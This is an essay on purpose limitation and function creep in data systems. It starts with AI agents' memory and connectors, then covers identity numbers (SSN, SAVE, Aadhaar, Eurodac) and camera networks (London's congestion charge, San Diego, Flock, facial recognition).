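# Purpose limitation and function creep in the memory and data connectors of AI agents

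## What purpose limitation and function creep mean

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for its user. Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a follow-up appointment with a neurologist. The agent searches her email, finds a referral letter that says she has epilepsy, checks her calendar and books the appointment with the clinic. The company that runs the agent may now hold a record of her epilepsy, and people with no part in the appointment could use it. A drug company would pay to advertise to her. Her car insurer would like to know about her condition, and so might her employer. The company that runs the agent could train its next model on the exchange. If she has a road accident, the police could ask for the record.

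Function creep can occur in AI agents through their connectors and persistent memory. A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in another service, such as email, a calendar or file storage. Persistent memory is information that an agent keeps after a session ends and can use in later ones, including saved facts, summaries and past chats.

A secondary use is any use of data other than the one that justified collecting them, whether or not it is lawful. The advertisement would be a secondary use, and so would a reminder to renew her prescription, which she might be glad to get. Two ideas, both much older than AI agents, are relevant to judging which secondary uses should cause concern. Purpose limitation is the rule that organisations must collect personal data for stated, specific purposes and must not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Function creep is a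 gradual, hardly noticed change in what people use a data system for that alters the system's character and is open to dispute.

### Where the rule came from

Purpose limitation goes back to *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report for the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare by an advisory committee led by the computer scientist Willis Ware. The committee recommended a federal code, with criminal penalties, based on five principles. One principle, an early form of purpose limitation, was that people must have a way to stop an organisation from using information it obtained about them for one purpose for another purpose without their consent.

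The committee's detailed rules are stricter than that. They forbid any use outside a system's stated purposes "as reasonably understood by the individual", unless that individual has explicitly given informed consent. Disclosing a use in small print would not be enough, because the test is what the woman with epilepsy reasonably took the booking to involve. The committee also wanted a record of every access to the data and every use of them, and it wanted anyone enlarging an existing system to give public notice early enough for the people affected to comment.

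In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted privacy guidelines that contain a revised version of the American principles, according to The IT Law Wiki. *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century* describes the guidelines as the foundation of most national data protection laws. Under them, an organisation must specify its purposes by the time it collects the data. It may later use the data only for those purposes, or for others that are "not incompatible" with them and that it specifies when it makes the change. Any other use needs the person's consent or the authority of law. When the OECD (2013) revised the guidelines, its experts judged these principles still sound and left them unchanged.

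The 1980 revision loosened the rule in two ways. The American committee had asked for consent to any other purpose, whereas the OECD let an organisation adopt a new purpose without asking if it was not incompatible with the old one. The OECD also let governments authorise new uses by law. The American committee had foreseen demands for data through legal process, but it wanted the organisation to notify the person before handing anything over. Much of the later argument about purpose limitation concerns how broad these two exceptions should be.

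The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) turned the principle into law that binds organisations directly across the EU. They must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, but the regulation treats archiving in the public interest, research and statistics as compatible from the start. The text may change. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR. That position now goes to three-way negotiations among the EU's institutions.

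### What makes a change of use "creep"

Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase "function creep", mostly without defining it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". Koops could find no earlier paper about the concept itself.

Function creep is a change in a system's proper activity, which is what people accept that the system is for. This is usually much narrower than what the system can do. A mail connector may be able to read ten years of email, but nobody would say that is what it is for. The change has to be transformative, meaning that the system becomes a different kind of thing, and it has to happen without people quite noticing. Koops points out that the word "creep" implies slowness, invisibility and stealth. Because the change is both transformative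 and hard to notice, it is contestable, meaning that people could reasonably object to it but have not had the chance to argue about it.

In the appointment example, the agent might first keep the clinic's address so that it can rebook, and then the diagnosis so that it can remind the woman to renew her prescription. Some months later it might use the diagnosis to rank the articles and products it shows her, and a year after that a drug company might pay for a better place in the ranking. Each step looks small, but together they turn a booking assistant into a channel for advertising to people with epilepsy, without anyone asking whether that is acceptable. This is what Koops means by writing that function creep looks like linear change but isn't.

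Koops considers a change imperceptible when it is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative". The engineers who built the ranking certainly knew about the change, and the company may have emailed users about updated terms. But a company can disclose every fact in such an email without acknowledging that the product has become something else.

Other writers use the phrase more loosely. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026), a study of automated background checks, defines it as "the unintended use of data for another purpose". This definition works for criminal records, but it makes function creep nearly the same as secondary use, and it would include the prescription reminder if nobody had planned it. Koops's narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a new feature from a change in what the whole system is.

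### Innovation, breaches and new laws

The objection to function creep can't just be that a function has changed, because plenty of good technology began as something else. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, even calls it "an inherent feature of innovation". For Koops, innovation becomes function creep when a qualitative change happens without the discussion it needs. Prins also warns that data lose quality when they move between purposes, a practical problem that gets less attention than privacy. An agent that guesses at epilepsy from a half-read email thread may guess well enough to pick the right clinic. The same guess in an insurer's file could be badly wrong, and the insurer would have no easy way to tell.

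Function creep differs from a data breach, in which someone gets at data without authority and the remedy is better security. The OECD guidelines accordingly separate security safeguards from limits on use. In the appointment case, the company's own staff can connect the memory to the advertising system using valid passwords and with their managers' approval. Even perfect encryption against outsiders would not stop them.

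New laws are harder to classify as function creep, because a legislature sometimes changes the permitted uses of data openly. The UK's data protection law now has an annex of purposes that count as compatible with the original one. The ICO's *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the British regulator, explains the annex to organisations. Anyone can read the list and campaign against it.

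*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes how American prescription databases started as tools for prescribers, gained connections to pharmacy boards across the country, and then opened to the police under state laws that explicitly allowed it. In many places they now serve as databases for criminal investigation. The paper calls this function creep. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) reserves the term for redeployment without clear legal authority or safeguards, so this case would probably not qualify under its definition, at least where the statutes came with safeguards.

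The broader usage seems right. A statute can give the police legal access to medical records even if the lawmakers who voted for it, or the patients, didn't understand that the records were becoming police records. A series of small amendments can transform a system as quietly as a series of software updates. But if lawmakers directly considered that change and approved it, "function creep" is the wrong term, however bad the law.

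*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that the term "function creep" describes a system expanding outward, and so leaves out systems that keep the same role but start to favour one way of performing it. For example, an agent that only books appointments could begin to favour clinics that pay a commission. Its stated purpose would still be booking appointments, so a check on purposes alone could easily miss the change.

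### Objections to the word

Koops says outright that "creep" is a pejorative term. People who work with data tend to see reuse as ordinary and often valuable. In *Understanding and improving data repurposing*, Parsons, Lukyanenko and colleagues describe unprecedented opportunities to use existing data for tasks that nobody anticipated at collection, with examples from healthcare and citizen science. On this view, calling reuse "creep" condemns it before anyone has looked at its effects. For example, the woman would have good reason to be pleased if the agent remembered her epilepsy and warned her that a new medicine may trigger seizures.

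The objection is fair against much of the literature, where "function creep" is often used in place of an argument. It has less force against Koops, who uses the label to call for a debate that has not yet taken place. A change can fit the definition and still prove worthwhile once people discuss it. Keeping "secondary use" as the neutral description removes most of the remaining difficulty.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, makes the opposite complaint, that the term "function creep" is too comforting because it presents a change of use as a lapse in a system otherwise under control. Kornweitz writes that face recognition and similar systems are "built to be repurposed" and that the ability to take on new functions is one of their main features, so changes of use are part of their normal operation. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function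 creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic on a related point. The statistical tools that find fraud, or phone customers about to switch provider, are also used to hunt for terrorists, which makes function creep "all but irresistible". Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, asked whether the EU's policy on internet-connected devices had built in the change of purpose from the beginning.

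Kornweitz's main example is the UN's World Food Programme, which holds biometric data on people who receive its aid. When it announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of passing data to the Americans and take revenge. According to the programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. Koops's definition does not apply because the system's activity had not changed, but the possibility of a new use still put people at risk.

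This criticism applies strongly to AI agents. Companies sell an agent as a helper for nearly anything, so it is difficult to say what its "proper activity" would be, or when it has strayed from it. Still, Kornweitz shows that we should expect flexible systems to be repurposed, not that any particular one will be. Predictions of creep often go beyond the evidence. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of writing on surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that discussions of creep were "largely speculative" and relied on earlier emergencies such as the aftermath of the September 11 attacks.

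Even when an agent has no single purpose, its use of a person's data can be tied to the purpose for which that person gave it access. The American committee of 1973 anticipated part of this approach with a test based on what the individual reasonably understood. The woman gave the agent access to her mailbox for an appointment, so that is the relevant purpose even if the agent is designed to do many other things.

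### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a fuller account of such expectations, called contextual integrity, in *Privacy in Context*. Under this theory, information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, patients tell doctors things they would not tell their employers, and everyone involved knows roughly where the information may go next.

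Five parameters describe any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence, for payment or under legal compulsion). Judging a new flow means comparing it with the accepted one.

| Parameter | Booking the appointment | Selling the advertisement |
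|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman, through her agent | The company that runs the agent |
| Recipient | The clinic's booking desk | An advertising system |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Diagnosis, referral, free dates | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to arrange her care | For payment, without her asking |

The diagnosis is the same in both columns, but the recipient and the terms differ, and a change in either could be enough to break the norms of medicine. A prescription reminder goes back to the woman herself and serves her care, so it easily meets those norms.

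Contextual integrity and purpose limitation can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the company announces from the start that it reads mail to book appointments and to show relevant offers. It has stated its purpose, though a lawyer might question whether the statement is specific enough. Even if it is, using a neurologist's letter to show offers is still objectionable under contextual integrity, because the letter is expected to stay confidential and a company cannot cancel that expectation with an announcement. Or suppose the woman has a seizure in the street and her agent gives the diagnosis to a paramedic. Hardly anyone would object, even though no one listed that purpose in advance.

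The theory is harder to apply where norms are still forming. It isn't obvious whether the company becomes a recipient when the agent opens the letter. Perhaps no one new has received the letter if the agent is like an ordinary mail program. But if the agent is more like a secretary, the letter has reached a new reader, and we have to ask what that reader may keep and repeat.

The type of information can also change. *Towards responsible surveillance in preventive health data-AI research* describes how systems combine details of lifestyle, environment and diet with medical data to predict health, which turns non-medical facts into medical information. An agent with access to pharmacy receipts and a calendar might infer epilepsy without opening the referral letter. No doctor would have disclosed anything, and it is unclear whether the norms of the clinic or those of the shop should apply to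 the inference.

A user's data can also be about other people. A letter from her neurologist may mention that her brother has seizures too. He never installed the agent or agreed to its terms, and her consent to a new use of her data would not obviously cover his.

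## Identity numbers that became links between databases

To combine what a clinic and a car insurer know about the woman with epilepsy, someone has to work out which record in each file is hers. Names are unreliable for this because people share them. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (Puckett, 2009) repeats a 1937 report that the Fred Smiths of New York City had formed Fred Smiths, Incorporated, because creditors and courts kept mixing them up. If both files hold a number that belongs only to her, a computer can join them in seconds.

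Issuing identity numbers takes a lot of work. US post offices handed out most of the first 35 million Social Security numbers, at a cost of $5.7 million. A later agency can avoid this work by asking people for the number they already have. Usually it only wants to keep its own files in order, but anyone with access can then join those files to the files of every other agency that uses the number. Ten databases with a shared number make 45 possible pairs, and forty make 780, so the possible joins grow much faster than the number of databases. Each new requirement also pushes more people to get the number, which makes it more useful to the next agency.

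### The Social Security number

The Social Security Board, which ran the new US pension scheme, created the Social Security number in 1936 solely to track workers' earnings. Workers wanted to know what else would happen to their details, and the board promised that only staff who needed them for Social Security work would see them. The board made this promise a regulation in 1937 and Congress made it law in 1939, as the federal judge Sooknanan (2026) recounts in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. The promise protected the board's files, but it didn't stop anyone else from asking people for their numbers.

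Others began using the Social Security number almost at once. State unemployment offices identified workers by it, and some employers preferred to hire people who had one, so within months the board was issuing numbers to anyone who applied. The board had first settled on a code of letters and digits, but switched to digits only because other agencies' tabulating machines couldn't read letters, which helped the number spread.

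In 1943 an executive order told federal agencies to use the Social Security number in any new system for identifying people. Most agencies ignored the order until they bought computers in the 1960s. The Civil Service Commission adopted the number for federal employees in 1961, the Internal Revenue Service for taxpayers in 1962 and the Department of Defense for soldiers in 1969. Most of the later uses that Puckett lists came from legislation.

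| Year | What the law added |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Banks and securities dealers must obtain every customer's number |
| 1975 | People need a number to qualify for federal benefits |
| 1976 | States may demand it for taxes, state programmes and driver's licences |
| 1981 | Adults must disclose it when a child in the household applies for school lunches |
| 1986 | Taxpayers must give one for each dependant over five |
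| 1988 | Blood donors and parents registering a birth join the list |
| 1994 | Courts may use it to select juries |
| 1996 | Professional licences, divorce decrees and death certificates must record it |

These changes were public, but a law about school lunches is a poor place to decide whether a country should have a national identity number. When officials did consider that question, they advised against it. A Social Security task force urged caution in 1971, and two years later the same federal report that gave purpose limitation its early form concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that the Social Security number was unsuitable as one. Congress still kept adding uses. This is close to function creep in Koops's sense, since hardly anyone acknowledged the combined effect of these steps.

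The reversals were small. In 1999 Congress repealed the rule that driver's licences must show the Social Security number, and since 2003 the Social Security Administration has refused to issue a number solely for a driver's licence. A 2008 executive order made the 1943 requirement optional. None of these measures required agencies to remove the number from existing files.

Reuse had benefits. In *Freakonomics* (2005), Levitt and Dubner report that about seven million children disappeared from American tax returns in 1987, when parents first had to give a number for each dependant they claimed. Many of those children had never existed. But the number also became a key tool for identity theft. Puckett cites a federal estimate of up to nine million victims a year.

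### Joining federal records in 2025 and 2026

Congress had tried to prevent such links between databases. In the 1960s officials proposed a federal data centre that would probably have indexed people by Social Security number. The public outcry led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts data sharing between agencies, with exceptions. When Congress amended the act in 1988, it added that nothing in the amendment authorised a national data bank.

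The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system about 40 years old that was originally meant to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. States could also use it to check voters, but an official had to look people up one at a time and normally needed an immigration number for each. Most citizens born in the United States don't have one, so SAVE was of little use for looking them up.

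In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling DHS and the Social Security Administration to help states find noncitizens on their voter rolls. On 15 May the two agencies signed a letter agreement linking SAVE to the Social Security master file, and a week later they launched the new version. An election office can now upload a whole list of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE sends the list to the Social Security Administration, which returns a citizenship code, a marker for anyone who has died, and the full number where the state supplied only the last four digits.

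The two sides joined their records in about eight weeks, without a new statute. They could do this so quickly because both could already identify people by the same number, which agencies had adopted over decades for other reasons. The slow spread of a number is easy to overlook, and it lets agencies later join records quickly and with little effort.

Prins's warning that data lose quality when they move between purposes applies to the Social Security Administration's citizenship records. Immigrants who become citizens have no duty to tell the agency until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so its file may still list them as foreign. The outdated entry hardly matters for tracking their earnings, but it can keep them from voting if the file is used to check citizenship. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the government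 had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. When true cases are this rare, even a small error rate matters a lot, because wrongly flagging one voter in 10,000 would produce 6,500 false alarms. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship.

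Sooknanan set aside the new SAVE in June 2026. She held that it broke the Social Security Act's ban on disclosure and several rules of the Privacy Act, including the duty to notify the public and allow comment before the change. DHS's internal documents had described the system as "not in compliance". In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused by two to one to suspend her ruling. Three weeks later, on 25 September, a Supreme Court majority suspended it in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), so the government may run the expanded system until the appeals end.

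The majority reasoned that blocking SAVE hampered federal help with running the midterm elections. This is the best argument for the reuse, because states have a duty to keep their voter rolls accurate and the government already holds records that bear on citizenship. The dissenters objected that the majority had not weighed the harm to recently naturalised citizens at all. NPR reports that the administration is now also using the system to compile lists of adult citizens in each state. The reuse may also be hard to undo. EPIC, a privacy group among the plaintiffs, notes that DHS settled a separate suit by Florida and other states by promising to keep the bulk uploads and the searches by Social Security number.

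Taxpayer numbers also became a link between tax and immigration records. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under a statute that allows some disclosures for criminal investigations. The statute requires the investigating agency to supply the taxpayer's address with its request, so it suits an investigator who already knows something about a particular suspect. ICE sent a file of about 1.28 million people. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that where a name and taxpayer number matched, the IRS released the person's last known address without checking the one ICE had given, and that some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS released 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee, 90.3% of them matched by number.

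Court rulings have differed depending on what the plaintiffs challenged. In February 2026 Edwards (2026), writing for a panel of the D.C. Circuit, refused to block the agreement itself, because the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a proper request. On 8 September the same court upheld an injunction against how the IRS had carried out the agreement. FedScoop quotes the court's finding that the procedure "indisputably contravenes" the tax code. A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already has. The government has appealed, and *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026) reports its arguments that the law authorises the disclosures and that the challengers have no standing to sue. The appeal court scheduled oral argument for 7 October.

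### Aadhaar

India created Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number tied to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph, to get welfare to the right people. Many poor Indians had no accepted proof of identity, and some people were drawing rations under invented names. The government set up the issuing authority in January 2009 by executive notification, without a statute. Enrolment was voluntary, but the authority's 2010 strategy paper left other public bodies free to require the number, and many did.

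From 2013, India's Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number, and in 2015 it confined Aadhaar to a short list of welfare schemes. Parliament then passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016 as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block. The act let the government demand the number for subsidies and benefits. Section 57 also let private companies use the system, requiring only a contract with the customer.

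Aadhaar gained three large new uses in 2017. A circular from the telecommunications department told phone companies to re-verify all their subscribers through Aadhaar. The Finance Act made the number compulsory for income tax returns, and an amendment to the money-laundering rules required it for bank accounts. By then well over a billion people had enrolled, so phone companies, banks and tax authorities could assume that nearly every customer or taxpayer had a number.

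In September 2018 the Supreme Court ruled on the whole scheme in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. By four to one it upheld the requirement to use Aadhaar for welfare and tax. It struck down the phone circular, the banking rule and the part of section 57 that let private companies use Aadhaar. But an ordinance in March 2019, which Parliament replaced with an act that July, let banks and phone companies use it again if the customer agreed. In January 2025 the government amended its rules so that other private firms could apply to use it, for purposes as broad as making life easier for residents. The legal difference from 2017 is that customers must now consent, which protects them only if firms offer another way to prove identity that is about as convenient.

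Evidence on whether Aadhaar improved welfare is mixed. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports a randomised trial in the state of Jharkhand, where people had to prove their identity by fingerprint to collect subsidised food. The check alone did not reduce theft from the scheme, and it excluded some people who were entitled to food. *Building State Capacity* (2016), an earlier study by the same economists, found that biometric smartcards in Andhra Pradesh made welfare payments faster and less corrupt. Those cards served two welfare programmes and did not depend on Aadhaar, so at least some of the gain from better identification is available without a number that the whole economy shares.

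### Eurodac and Britain's wartime register

Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers, uses fingerprints to identify people. Unlike an identity number, a fingerprint does not have to be memorised and cannot be replaced with a new one. A regulation of 2000 created the system solely to determine whether another member state had already registered an asylum seeker and so should handle the claim. It began operating in 2003.

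A second regulation, adopted in 2013, let national police forces and Europol search the fingerprints from July 2015 when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. Police must first try other databases, and they need grounds to think the search will help. Governments argued that a print from a crime scene might match no other record they held. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that the Commission had not shown that police needed the access. The objection is serious, because the change exposed asylum seekers to criminal searches that most other residents never face.

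EU legislation in 2019 then provided for a shared identity store linking Eurodac with records of visas, border crossings and foreigners' criminal convictions. A 2024 regulation, applying from 12 June 2026, added facial images, names and copies of identity documents to Eurodac, lowered the minimum age from 14 to six, and made controlling irregular migration a purpose in its own right. Lawmakers approved each step openly and have not reversed any of the main ones.

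Britain later abolished the system it set up under the National Registration Act of September 1939, which gave everyone a number and an identity card for national service, security and rationing. Sylvanus Vivian, the official who designed it, had seen a register from the First World War decay because people had no reason to keep their entries up to date. He gave the new register what he called "parasitic vitality" by tying the card to the ration book, so he planned at least one of the links from the start. The historian Jon Agar writes in *Identity cards in Britain* (2005) that 39 government agencies were using the records eleven years after the Act.

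British police routinely asked motorists for their wartime identity cards. In December 1950 an officer stopped Clarence Willcock for speeding, and Willcock refused to show his card. The High Court upheld his conviction in 1951 because the wartime act was still in force, but Lord Chief Justice Goddard criticised the police for routinely using a security law in peacetime and said that this made people resent the police. The government scrapped the cards in February 1952. By then the National Health Service had built its central register of patients on the wartime identity register, and many people kept their wartime identity number as their NHS number into the 1990s.

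## Camera networks that gained new users and new analysis

A number plate is an identity number that drivers have to display in public. A camera that can read it can link a passing car to any database that lists the owner, so a camera network can join records much as the Social Security number does. These networks grow when new bodies gain access to the footage, for example when a transport authority lets detectives search it. They also grow when software starts to read plates, recognise faces or find every red pickup truck in pictures from cameras already on the street. Someone has to decide to give a new body access, and that decision is usually documented, but new analysis can arrive in a software update without anyone consulting the council that approved the cameras again.

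### London's congestion charge

London has charged drivers to enter its centre since 2003, and Transport for London (TfL) uses cameras that read number plates to check who has paid. The Metropolitan Police Service's *Second Annual Report to the Home Secretary* dates police access to 2004, when TfL agreed to share plate data for national security only. Police had to apply case by case until July 2007. Then, days after a failed attempt to bomb the West End, the Home Secretary exempted the transfers from parts of the Data Protection Act, and anti-terrorism officers got live access.

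The Home Office promised that police would not use data from London's congestion-charge cameras to fight ordinary crime, the Camden New Journal (2007) reported. The security writer Bruce Schneier didn't believe it, and predicted in *Function Creep in London Congestion-Charge Cameras* (2007) that exceptions for "more routine police matters" would soon follow.

They did follow, though it took about eight years. In 2011 a new certificate added the cameras of the Low Emission Zone, which charges polluting lorries, but still only for national security. In 2015 Boris Johnson, then mayor, gave the police direct access for general policing. According to the Mayor of London's *MD1439 Delegation to Transport for London (TfL)*, this was so that the police would avoid the cost of building their own camera network. American agencies had adopted the Social Security number for much the same reason. A paper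 by the London Assembly member Siân Berry notes that TfL kept the data for up to two months, and the police would keep their copy for a further two years.

Johnson had put the idea in his 2012 manifesto, and about eight in ten people who answered a public consultation supported it. That makes it hard to call the 2015 decision function creep in Koops's sense, even though it broke the 2007 assurance. The term fits the next step better. In May 2022 Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, signed *MD2977*, which let the police receive "enhanced contextual imagery" as well as plate readings, and also covered road-charging schemes that nobody had yet designed. Khan did not consult the public first, and OnLondon's *Green Party AM in legal challenge over Met access* reports that Berry and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, sought judicial review for that reason.

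Khan later said police access to the newest cameras would need another privacy assessment and another decision from him. In a written answer from November 2024 (Turrell and Khan, *Question No*, 2024), he said the police could request data from those cameras to investigate crimes, and that officials were considering a live feed from a limited number of them.

### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego got its cameras through a lighting project. In December 2016 the city's environmental department asked the council to approve energy-saving streetlights, which General Electric would finance with a $30 million loan. About 3,000 of the lights would carry cameras and sensors to count cars, pedestrians and free parking spaces. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, found that the hearings lasted only minutes and that one page in the council's papers listed "Surveillance" among the possible data services.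 Councilman Chris Cate recalled that staff had assured him police couldn't get the raw video because another company held it.

The City of San Diego promised residents in a 2018 fact sheet, *San Diego's SMART City Program*, that the streetlights would collect no personally identifiable information. That promise described the counts the city planned to use. The devices calculated those counts from video, and the raw video was stored for five days.

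In mid-2018 a San Diego police lieutenant investigating a killing realised that one of the cameras overlooked the scene. By August police had access to the footage, and they later wrote their own rules for using it. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) reports that the video was used in more than 200 investigations, including some into vandalism. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, officers consulted the footage at least 35 times in five days.

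Goodman and Paul doubt that "creep" fully describes what happened, because the contract had provided for video and data mining from the start. The fact sheet also mentioned gunshot detection and deterring crime. But a contract clause does little to inform people who never discuss it, and Cate and another councilman who had voted for the lights learned about the police access from a reporter, more than two years after the vote.

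The police use outlasted the original one. When the contract expired in June 2020, Ubicquia, which had taken over the system, offered to keep supplying footage to the police for free after the devices stopped collecting traffic and environmental data. According to In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"*, the mayor accepted, and changed his mind only after further protest. When the city then tried to switch off the cameras, it couldn't do so without switching off the lights too.

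The council responded in 2022 with the TRUST ordinance, which requires the council and a privacy advisory board to review surveillance technology before the police can use it. The council must also reconsider its approval every year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complains that the council later cut many of the ordinance's transparency provisions. In August 2023 the council approved 500 new streetlight cameras with plate readers, this time openly for police use.

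At the annual review in November 2025, the advisory board urged the city to stop using the plate readers until the police fixed a list of problems, but the council voted five to three to keep them. A year later it emerged that the police department's internal affairs unit had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an improper relationship. The department said it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations and that its policy allowed this. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that on 16 November the council then voted unanimously to end the plate-reader programme and five to two to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras.

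The department may well have been right about its policy, in which case the councillors had approved a purpose broad enough to include a use that shocked them. By noon the next day every officer except two administrators had lost access, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a repost of a San Diego Union-Tribune article. The city is having the remaining data deleted, except what officers had already saved as evidence.

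### Flock's shared network

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, supplied San Diego's plate readers and works with thousands of American police departments. Its cameras photograph each passing car, and its software records the plate, make, colour, time and place. To trace a car, an officer enters a reason and searches. The search can cover the officer's own city, other agencies that share their data, or every agency in the country that has joined Flock's national lookup. Police typically search without a warrant. A town that buys a few cameras to find stolen cars can therefore end up supplying sightings to police across the country.

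Flock logs every search, and each city's log includes outsiders' searches of its cameras, which has made the network unusually easy to investigate. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* used the records of one police department, in Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 searches that local and state police around the country had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE". ICE had no contract with Flock, but it could ask local officers to run searches.

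404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* later found 38 immigration searches by Florida's wildlife police in an Indiana university's records. Reader Supported News' *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* describes similar searches of cameras installed by Texas school districts.

In the best-known search, sheriff's deputies in Johnson County, Texas, looked nationwide for the car of a woman who had had an abortion. Flock Safety says they were looking for a missing person who might be in danger and that she was never under criminal investigation. It also says its audit of all searches found no credible case of police using the system to find women seeking healthcare. But 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* reports on documents, obtained by EFF, in which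 the authorities considered charging her. The deputies could have been both worried about her and looking for a crime. The reason in a search log wouldn't settle the question, because it records only what the officer chose to write.

After Illinois passed a law in 2024, Flock made agencies confirm that they would follow the state's rules. In March 2025 it switched off the national lookup for California, which forbids sharing plate data across state lines. In June it began blocking searches in some states if the stated reason contained words linked to immigration or reproductive health. This filter is Flock's main technical remedy, but an officer can get past it by typing "investigation" as the reason.

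Flock's system also automatically compares each new plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. These searches bypass the filter because no officer has to enter a reason for them. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one widely used hotlist targets immigrants on behalf of ICE.

In August 2025, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, conceded that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) disclosed limited pilots with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. A year later he told the Associated Press that cities could now block outside searches tied to immigration (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*).

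Many cities ended their contracts without waiting. Santa Cruz did so in January 2026 and Mountain View, also in California, in February, after its police chief disclosed that unauthorised agencies had searched the city's data for more than a year. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request uncovered 1.6 million outside searches, according to Petrovich (2026), in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*. Most were probably routine searches that covered many places at once, including Pflugerville, but the town hadn't known how many there were. The city manager had staff cover the lenses before the council voted.

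Audit logs can miss some access to data even when people fill them in honestly. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) points out that the city's logs probably covered only its own section of Flock's system, so the city had no practical way to check independently whether anyone had reached the data by another route. The board recommended asking Flock for a signed assurance. It also found that nobody at the city seemed to be reading the security audits Flock already supplied, and that the audit it examined did not cover privacy.

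### Crimes solved

Other councils reviewed the same record and kept the cameras. Oklahoma City renewed its contract in August 2026 with new oversight conditions. Carrollton, Texas, renewed 82 cameras in September, and the headline of a report on that decision, *It's the best tool we have* (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026), summarizes the case for them.

The cameras do help in particular cases. San Diego's first streetlight cameras recorded a jail deputy shooting a fleeing man in the back, and prosecutors used the footage to convict the deputy. According to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, police reported that the newer plate readers had helped in 11 homicide cases.

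It is much less clear how many of these cases the police would have solved without the cameras. Estimating that requires a comparison, and the board complained that it had none. It asked for the city's yearly number of homicides and for figures on solved cases from before the cameras arrived. Sitton (2026), in *After Flock came to Hillcrest, hate crimes dropped*, reports that some residents of San Diego's main LGBTQ+ neighbourhood credit the readers for the drop in hate crimes. They may be right, but crime in a single neighbourhood can fall for many reasons.

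### Faces, and footage already stored

Live face recognition goes further than tracking cars, because it can also identify people who aren't driving. The software finds each face in a video feed, converts it into a set of measurements and compares them with those of people on a watchlist. If two sets are similar enough, it alerts an officer. In principle, any camera with a sharp enough picture can supply the feed. Police in Britain have mostly used cameras set up for the purpose, often on vans, but in October 2025 the Metropolitan Police began a trial in Croydon with cameras fixed to street furniture. The force reported 962 arrests from live face recognition in the year to September 2025, and ten false alerts from more than three million faces. The arrest figure has the same gap as San Diego's count of homicide cases.

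No British statute specifically authorised police use of live facial recognition when it began. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that the force had used it unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. The ruling did not ban the technology, and forces kept using it under revised policies. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework.

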